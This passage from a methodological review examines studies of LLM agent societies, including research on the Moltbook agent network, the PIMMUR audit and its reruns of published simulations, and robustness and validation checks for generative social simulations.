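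Li and colleagues therefore shuffled the scores among the posts in each window and recalculated the result. Shuffling leaves the agent's posts unchanged but breaks their link to the votes. If agents learned from votes, the real values would be higher than the shuffled ones, but both sets centred on zero and overlapped almost completely.

A second test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. Agents moved no closer to the post they had commented on than to a random post from the same day. The random post serves as a baseline because two agents can become more alike just by following the same news.

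Li and colleagues also looked for leaders. They ranked agents each day with PageRank, which gives a high score to accounts that receive replies from other high-scoring accounts. The top accounts kept changing. When the researchers posted questions asking who was influential or which posts were representative, the agents' answers did not converge, and the agents often cited things that did not exist. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents lack a shared social memory.

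Feng and colleagues argue that agents seek rewards. They found each agent's most upvoted post and compared what the agent wrote before and after it. Among 9,214 agents with a usable persona, 71% matched their persona less well afterwards, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They attribute this drift to the reward of being upvoted.

But the posts written after the reward also come later in each agent's history, and the same team found that agents drift away from their personas during their first week anyway. Token-trading commands, which made up 57.2% of all posts in the data and mostly appeared on 9 February, also confound the comparison. An agent that posted them would have moved away from its persona whatever votes it had received. Splitting each agent's history at a randomly chosen post would show how much of the drift occurs without a reward.

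The claim that agents post more after a success has a similar weakness. The agents with the most karma, a running total of approval, wrote about 60% of their posts after their most successful one, compared with about 35% for agents near the middle of the ranking. But karma accumulates, so agents may rank high because they kept posting.

The two teams' results are compatible, because agents could post more often after an upvote, and move away from their personas, without moving towards whatever earned the votes. Neither team measured opinions. If Dorothy gets 50 upvotes for criticising Ellen Voss and repeats the criticism three times, the votes have changed her activity but not her view. If she starts to agree with Voss but keeps writing about the clinic, the embeddings of her posts may hardly change, because they mostly capture the topic.

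The shuffled test also can't detect a response to votes that the agent never saw, and when most posts in a window have the same score, the division into best and worst is arbitrary. Nor can it assess agents that post only a few times. Li and colleagues say that Moltbook's agents have memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say that they have none that persists between sessions. The answer may depend on how each owner configured the agent. If many agents store nothing, we should expect a lack of lasting influence.

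The result therefore differs from the controlled experiments, in which the program puts neighbours' messages into each agent's prompt and agents often move towards their neighbours' views. On Moltbook, an agent may see an opposing view once and never retrieve it again.

### Complaints about spam

Feng and colleagues used the token flood to study norms. They found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, of which 305 were complaints. Some came from communities that the spam had not reached. Feng and colleagues interpret this as enforcement across community boundaries.

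Agents did complain, but this analysis did not measure whether the complaints affected the offenders, which enforcement would require. An agent whose prompt contains a feed full of identical commands may also remark on them because they are the most noticeable thing in the prompt. Feng and colleagues also found recurring types of post in 130 of 189 communities and counted them as norms. Some of these were the token commands themselves, and a common script would produce that repetition even if no agent had learned from another.

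### Who is writing?

In early February 2026, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 accounts each. De Marzo and colleagues found that only about 185,000 accounts, about 12% of the registered total, had ever posted or commented. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, a security hole let people post directly as any agent, and some of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

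Li tried to separate human from autonomous activity by timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it on a whim makes the intervals irregular. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean:

CoV = σ / μ

Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group and the rest in between.

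These percentages are not good estimates of how many agents acted alone. Suppose an agent checks the site exactly on schedule, with no human involved, and posts on a random fraction p of its checks. Its coefficient is then

CoV = √(1 − p).

An agent that posts on one check in ten has a coefficient of 0.95, just below the human-influenced range. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous. Interruptions can also raise the coefficient. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of zero, but one 44-hour gap among 20 regular intervals raises it to about 1.4. Moltbook was offline for about that long at the start of February, so an analysis that includes the gap could misclassify autonomous agents as human-influenced. The method can also make the opposite error, because an owner can schedule advertisements at perfectly regular intervals.

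Li relies on the shutdown to validate the method, since every owner had to log their agents in again afterwards. But the paper gives two incompatible explanations of what happened. One is that human-operated agents returned first, based on the irregular timing of 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours. The other is that scheduled agents resumed before their owners re-engaged, which raised the autonomous share to 47.9% over the first few days. Both figures may be correct, since they cover different periods. Timing also had no significant relationship with promotional wording or with the owners' profiles.

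Li traced six viral themes to their first posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. Another reason this finding is weaker than it looks is that only four of the six authors could be classified by timing. Four authors drawn at random from all those classified would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Li's evidence of large-scale manipulation is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments in the main comment data, nearly all on 5 February, and when several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. De Marzo and colleagues found a similar concentration over eight months. The spam-flooded posts they removed were 0.8% of posts but held about half of all stored comments. Any average over comments therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers filtered out spam.

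De Marzo and colleagues are probably right that people could not have steered so many interactions one by one, but an owner can affect thousands of posts with a single instruction. The platform can influence every agent in the same way. Holtz found the phrase "my human" in roughly 9.4% of messages and noted that it has no parallel on human social media. Li found its likely source in Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

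Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to identify six changes over 40 days. New limits on posting took effect at once. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist. After a redesign of the checklist in early March, the daily number of posts halved. This is some of the best evidence about what drives behaviour on the site, but every agent received the changes at the same time, so there was no control group.

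Human involvement in Moltbook matters more for some claims than for others. Owners write instructions for most AI agents in practical use, so their influence is part of how such agents behave together. Human involvement is a serious problem for claims that agents founded a religion or turned against humanity of their own accord. It also makes Moltbook less reliable as a model of human society, because some of the apparently human behaviour may come from people.

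### Moltbook after the launch

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it had acquired Moltbook. The site's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's AI research division (Reuters, *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*, 2026). By then activity was falling. De Marzo and colleagues counted about 124,000 active agents a week at the peak and less than a tenth of that later. In early October the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents joined daily.

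Most of the studies therefore describe a launch, with its publicity, spam and abandoned experiments. De Marzo and colleagues could check which patterns lasted, and found that the slow growth of upvotes and the decay of attention persisted for eight months. The distribution of comments per post changed shape after the launch, so a study that ended in February would have reported a regularity that later disappeared.

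## Audits that rerun simulations with changed designs

Researchers can rerun a simulation if its code and prompts are public, which they can't do with Moltbook. Changing the simulation's design then shows how much a finding depends on that design. *The PIMMUR Principles*, revised in September 2026, is the largest check of this kind. It surveys 576 simulation studies from 350 papers and reruns five published simulations.

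### Six criteria

The acronym stands for profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. The table lists the rule the auditors applied for each criterion and the percentage of studies that passed. The percentages exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

| Criterion | A study passes if | All 576 studies | Opinion dynamics (57) | Open-ended societies (10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
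| Profile | its agents have personas or roles | 85.4 | 75.0 | 100 |
| Interaction | one agent's output affects another's input | 92.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Memory | agents act repeatedly and keep some record | 83.5 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Minimal control | its prompts don't push agents towards the reported result | 46.7 | 53.1 | 37.5 |
| Unawareness | most models can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7 | 30.6 | 87.5 |
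| Realism | it compares its results with data about people | 36.1 | 38.2 | 0 |

Only 14 studies, or 2.4%, met all six criteria. Few studies would pass all six even if each criterion were only moderately hard to meet. If the criteria were unrelated, multiplying the six pass rates would give about 4%. The pass rates for individual criteria are more informative. Most researchers give their agents different descriptions and let them exchange messages, but fewer than half write neutral prompts, and just over a third check the outcome against human data.

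The rules for profile and memory are also lenient. A study meets the memory rule if it keeps old messages in the prompt, although the auditors' own definition requires agents to absorb information and re-express it.

Open-ended societies, a group that includes Smallville and Moltbook, scored 87.5% on unawareness and zero on realism. The unawareness score is high partly because a study without a target phenomenon gives a model little to recognise. It also rests on very few studies, probably seven out of eight. The realism score matters for any claim that these simulated towns behave like human ones.

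### Five reruns

The auditors chose simulations that had complete public code, claimed a resemblance to human behaviour, and broke the rule on minimal control or unawareness.

| Simulation | What the auditors changed | Original design | New design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False news among 30 agents | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% believed it at the end | 32.8% believed it |
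| Friendships among three agents | Added personalities and conversation, and hid who liked whom | 60.7% of trios balanced | 34.4% balanced |
| Retelling along a chain of 15 agents | Removed "as accurately as possible" | Slower loss of meaning | Faster loss of meaning |
| Following others on quiz questions | Replaced a list of others' answers with a conversation | Odds of switching about 1.5 times as high | Less switching |
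| Choosing friends in a growing network | Replaced friend counts with conversations | A few agents collected most of the friends | The same pattern |

The false-news result is the clearest case of steering. The original prompt said that humans often show confirmation bias and that the agents should do the same, and they repeated this when explaining why they believed a story. Deleting the instruction cut belief by 23 percentage points. When the auditors reworded both prompts without changing their meaning, deleting the instruction still cut belief, but by 16 points. The auditors ran each version 18 times, across only six stories.

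False news still spread under the neutral prompt, and a third of the agents believed it. The neutral prompt also didn't necessarily make the agents behave more like people. When a story conflicted with basic science, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, the agents used general knowledge to reject it, and nearly all such runs ended within five rounds with no agent believing the story. The neutral prompt removed the experimenter's push but not the model's own leaning, which the re-asking control is designed to measure.

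The friendship simulation tests balance theory, which holds that a trio is stable if all three like each other, two friends share an enemy, or all three are enemies. In the original version, each agent was told who liked whom and had to state whether its opinion of another agent would now be positive or negative. In the new version, agents had to infer who liked whom from conversation, and a program classified their written impressions as positive or negative.

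*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that balance vanishes when agents have to work out relationships for themselves, but 34.4% of trios were still balanced at the end of those runs. The runs began from all 64 possible combinations of likes and dislikes. If a pair counts as friends or enemies only when the feeling is mutual, just five of those combinations (8%) are balanced, about a quarter of the final share. In some of the trios that ended balanced, all three agents may have become friends, since agents in the new version were markedly friendly and often stayed on good terms with two agents who were enemies of each other.

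The auditors also tested some of the changes separately. Conversation alone made almost no difference, but they report drops of 14 points with varied profiles and 26 points with unawareness. They attribute the larger drop to models no longer recognising the theory. However, they made agents unaware by withholding the relationships, and an agent can't take its friend's side against an enemy it doesn't know about. A better test would give agents the same facts in a form that doesn't resemble the textbook, such as office gossip.

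The retelling experiment shows that a neutral prompt can strengthen an effect, since messages drifted from the original more quickly without the instruction to be accurate. The auditors found no significant difference between the neutral prompt and one that required agents to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079), but a result so close to significance doesn't show that the two are alike. Whether the instruction to be accurate counts as steering depends on the human experiment used for comparison. If participants in that experiment had to retell the story accurately, the agents should have the same instruction.

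In the quiz experiment, the new design changed both how clearly agents could see the majority and how natural the setting was. People on real platforms often see how many others chose an option, so a list of answers may be more realistic for a study of online voting.

The network experiment started from a 2023 simulation in which newcomers chose whom to befriend and a few agents became very popular. In such a network, the share of agents with k friends falls roughly as

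share(k) ∝ k^(−α).

The exponent α was 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the new one, a difference well within the margin of error. This is modest confirmation, because with 300 agents, too few are popular to estimate the tail's shape precisely. The auditors could not afford the original 2,500 agents. If each newcomer talks to everyone already present, 300 agents need 44,850 conversations, and 2,500 need more than three million.

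Across the five reruns, three effects became weaker, one became stronger and one barely changed. None clearly reversed, although the paper's summary says that such phenomena often vanish or reverse. The five studies were chosen for their flaws, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the 576 studies would fail a rerun.

### Problems with the audit itself

To judge steering, the auditors gave six models each prompt and the study's goal. The models flagged 50.6% of prompts on average, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The auditors compared these verdicts with human ones for 33 simulations. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. The two models that agreed most with the human judges flagged 45% and 52% of prompts, so the 50.6% average is probably close to correct. It may be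 somewhat high, because the models often treated a personality description as an order to behave in a certain way, which the human judges did not.

Models' ability to recognize the experiment is a harder problem. The auditors showed each model a study's instructions, told it to forget them, and asked it to identify the experiment and name the phenomenon. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases. But as in the naming-game dispute, recognizing an experiment may not change a model's output, and the model may not be able to infer the expected outcome. A model given Dorothy's prompt would easily name "opinion dynamics" without being able to infer whether the researcher expects her to soften.

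The models in the test are also much newer than many of the simulations. GPT-5.6 Terra may recognise a prompt from 2023 because its training data included the paper describing it, whereas the GPT-3.5 agents in the original study could not have been trained on that paper. The same team had earlier tested older models and found a recognition rate of 50.8%. The team takes the increase as a sign that more capable models make worse participants. That may be true, but the earlier check covered only 39 papers, so comparing the two rates doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

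One proposed remedy is to run agents on models trained only on old text, which can't describe experiments devised later. Such a model would be useful for simulating a classic conformity experiment but a poor choice for a present-day mayoral election, because its training text would also contain nothing about the town's recent politics.

Some of the criteria matter only for claims about people. The audit's discussion excludes studies of how a collection of machines behaves, but its survey scores every included study on all six criteria. For example, the audit faults the telephone-game experiments of Perez and colleagues because the agents paraphrase a message without absorbing it. That is a serious gap in a study of how people pass on rumours, but not in a study of AI systems that summarise each other's summaries. Using identical agents is also acceptable if the study is about a system that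 a company plans to build that way.

### Details that should make no difference

A design can meet all six criteria and still produce a result that depends on a trivial choice, such as whether the persona is written as a paragraph or a table. In May 2026, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* argued that researchers should measure the effect of such choices before drawing conclusions, and tested this effect in two simulations.

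In one simulation, two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise its own payoff. With GPT-5.2, agents whose persona was a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents whose persona was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms also increased cooperation, while changing the format of the agents' memories had little effect.

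These results make it hard to trust any simulation that used one persona format and one model. Checking a single extra model is not enough, because a researcher who happened to choose DeepSeek would have concluded that formatting was harmless.

The other simulation placed 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation in a social network. The researchers measured how much interaction stayed within each camp, with 0 meaning no preference for one's own side. This was 0.14 when the starting network was least sorted by opinion, and 0.25 and 0.29 when it was slightly more sorted. Showing agents ten posts at a time instead of five raised the value from 0.25 to 0.28, but changing how often agents were active or how much they remembered made no significant difference. Because opinions could not change, the experiment tested who talks to whom and did not test persuasion.

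If a result depends on who has contact with whom in a town, the researcher should say which towns it holds for, since those contacts are a real feature of the town. A result that depends on whether personas are written as bullet points is an artefact, at least as a claim about people, because the format exists only in the simulation. The proposed audit therefore classifies findings as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. Its requirements are stricter for policy recommendations than for exploratory studies, which keeps the audit manageable for small research groups.

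### From a stable pattern to an explanation

A result that survives every change of format may still not reflect how people behave. Larooij and Törnberg classify checks by whether they use outside evidence and whether they rely on someone's judgement. Watching a run and judging it sensible uses no outside evidence and relies on judgement. Asking human judges, as the Smallville researchers did, adds outside evidence but still relies on judgement. Robustness tests don't rely on judgement, but they use no outside evidence. Only a statistical comparison with real data uses outside evidence without relying on judgement.

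In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the published version of their review, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue that language models may worsen the replication crisis that agent-based modelling has already had. Other researchers could almost never reproduce published agent-based models, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. Language-model agents are harder to inspect, and their behaviour may become erratic in situations unlike those in their training data.

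Matching real data does not show why a pattern occurs, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* offers a scale for distinguishing the claim that a simulation reproduces a pattern from the claim that it explains the pattern. The scale applies to the mayoral election as follows.

| Level | What the researcher adds | Example |
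| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A running simulation | Agents post about Voss, and the researcher watches |
| 1 | A defined pattern that the simulation produces | Ratings split into two groups at least two points apart |
| 2 | A hypothesis that links parts of the program to parts of the world | The town splits because people drop contacts they disagree with |
| 3 | Evidence that could have contradicted the hypothesis | The split disappears when agents can't drop contacts, and real voters do drop them |

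The scale is useful because it exposes a common mistake: researchers show that their agents remember facts and hold sensible conversations, then treat this as support for a claim about the whole town. Showing that the agents' memory works is like showing that the rule for moving counters works in Schelling's model. It confirms that part of the program works but provides no evidence about why towns divide.

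On this scale, prompted confirmation bias can be a legitimate part of a level 2 hypothesis, for example that biased readers keep false news circulating. But any relevant evidence, however weak, brings a model to level 3, so reaching that level does not make the explanation likely to be true.

### Convincing words and group-level errors

The text that agents produce can mislead the people who check it. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* uses the term "fluency fallacy" for the failure to tell sound decisions from unsound ones when both come with a well-written justification. It proposes to measure this with

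F = 1 − AUC,

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sound decision gets a higher plausibility score than a randomly chosen unsound one. Suppose that judges score ten decisions by Dorothy that follow from her record and ten that rest on conversations she never had. These make 100 pairs. If the sound decision scores higher in 55 of them, and there are no ties, F is 0.45, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give.

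Nobody has yet reported this index for a simulated town, so we don't know how badly fluency misleads judges there. In any case, evaluators can easily guard against it by looking at ratings, votes and movements before they read any dialogue. In Emergence AI's towns, some agents who claimed to be poor still had money in their accounts, which evaluators could not have learned from the messages alone.

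The "micro-to-macro validity gap" describes how small faults in a model, such as the excessive agreeableness seen in Smallville, can become large faults in a group, such as a consensus that no real town would reach. To track the loss of variety, the paper proposes

H(t) = 1 − Var(xₜ) / Var(x₀),

where xₜ stands for the agents' opinions after t rounds. If the standard deviation of opinions falls from 1.41 to 0.70, H is about 0.75. The same number could describe real persuasion, so it points to a fault only when comparable human groups keep more of their variety.

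The paper also suggests replacing the agents with simple ones that ignore each other and pick answers at random, in the same proportions as the originals. If the group result stays the same, conversation doesn't explain it. However, agents that copy the overall proportions will automatically reproduce the town's average and spread, so the test can be informative only about patterns that the proportions don't determine, such as whether friends end up agreeing with each other.

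### An order of checks for one study

To show that Voss's town splits when residents can drop contacts they disagree with, a researcher should start with the checks that take the least effort, because a faulty prompt would invalidate every later run.

1. Write down whether the claim is about voters or AI agents, how to measure the split, and what would refute it. Here, the standard deviation of ratings after 20 rounds should be at least 0.3 higher when agents can drop contacts.
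2. Delete every sentence that the program can run without. An instruction to distrust opponents either goes or becomes a separate condition. Two people should judge the prompts, with models as a first filter.
3. Ask the model what result the study expects. If it predicts a split, give agents the same information under a different cover story and see whether their behaviour changes.
4. In a small pilot, write the personas as paragraphs, lists and tables, and ask about Voss in both favourable and unfavourable wording.
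5. Add the controls: agents that answer repeatedly without talking, agents that write but read nothing, and agents with randomly assigned contacts.
6. Run the main comparison many times on several families of models.
7. Calculate the result from ratings and contacts before reading any conversation. Then change one fact, such as Voss's position on the clinic, and check that opinions move in a sensible direction.
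8. For a claim about voters, compare the changes with those of real people who read similar posts and could choose whom to talk to.

The pilot in step 4 saves a lot of money. With 25 agents, 20 rounds and two model calls per agent per round, one run takes 1,000 calls. Thirty runs with the option to drop contacts and thirty without, on each of three models, take 180,000 calls. Testing all three persona formats at that scale would take 540,000. The pilot uses one version of the town and ten runs per format on each model, which takes 90,000 calls and would reveal any effect as large as the one in the prisoner's dilemma.

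Suppose the option to drop contacts raises the spread by 0.5 on one model, 0.4 on another and 0 on the third. If the claim is about AI agents, the researcher can publish it for the first two models only. If it is about voters, the disagreement between models counts against it, because the voters are the same whichever model the researcher uses. Only the human data in step 8 can then show which of the three models, if any, matches the town.
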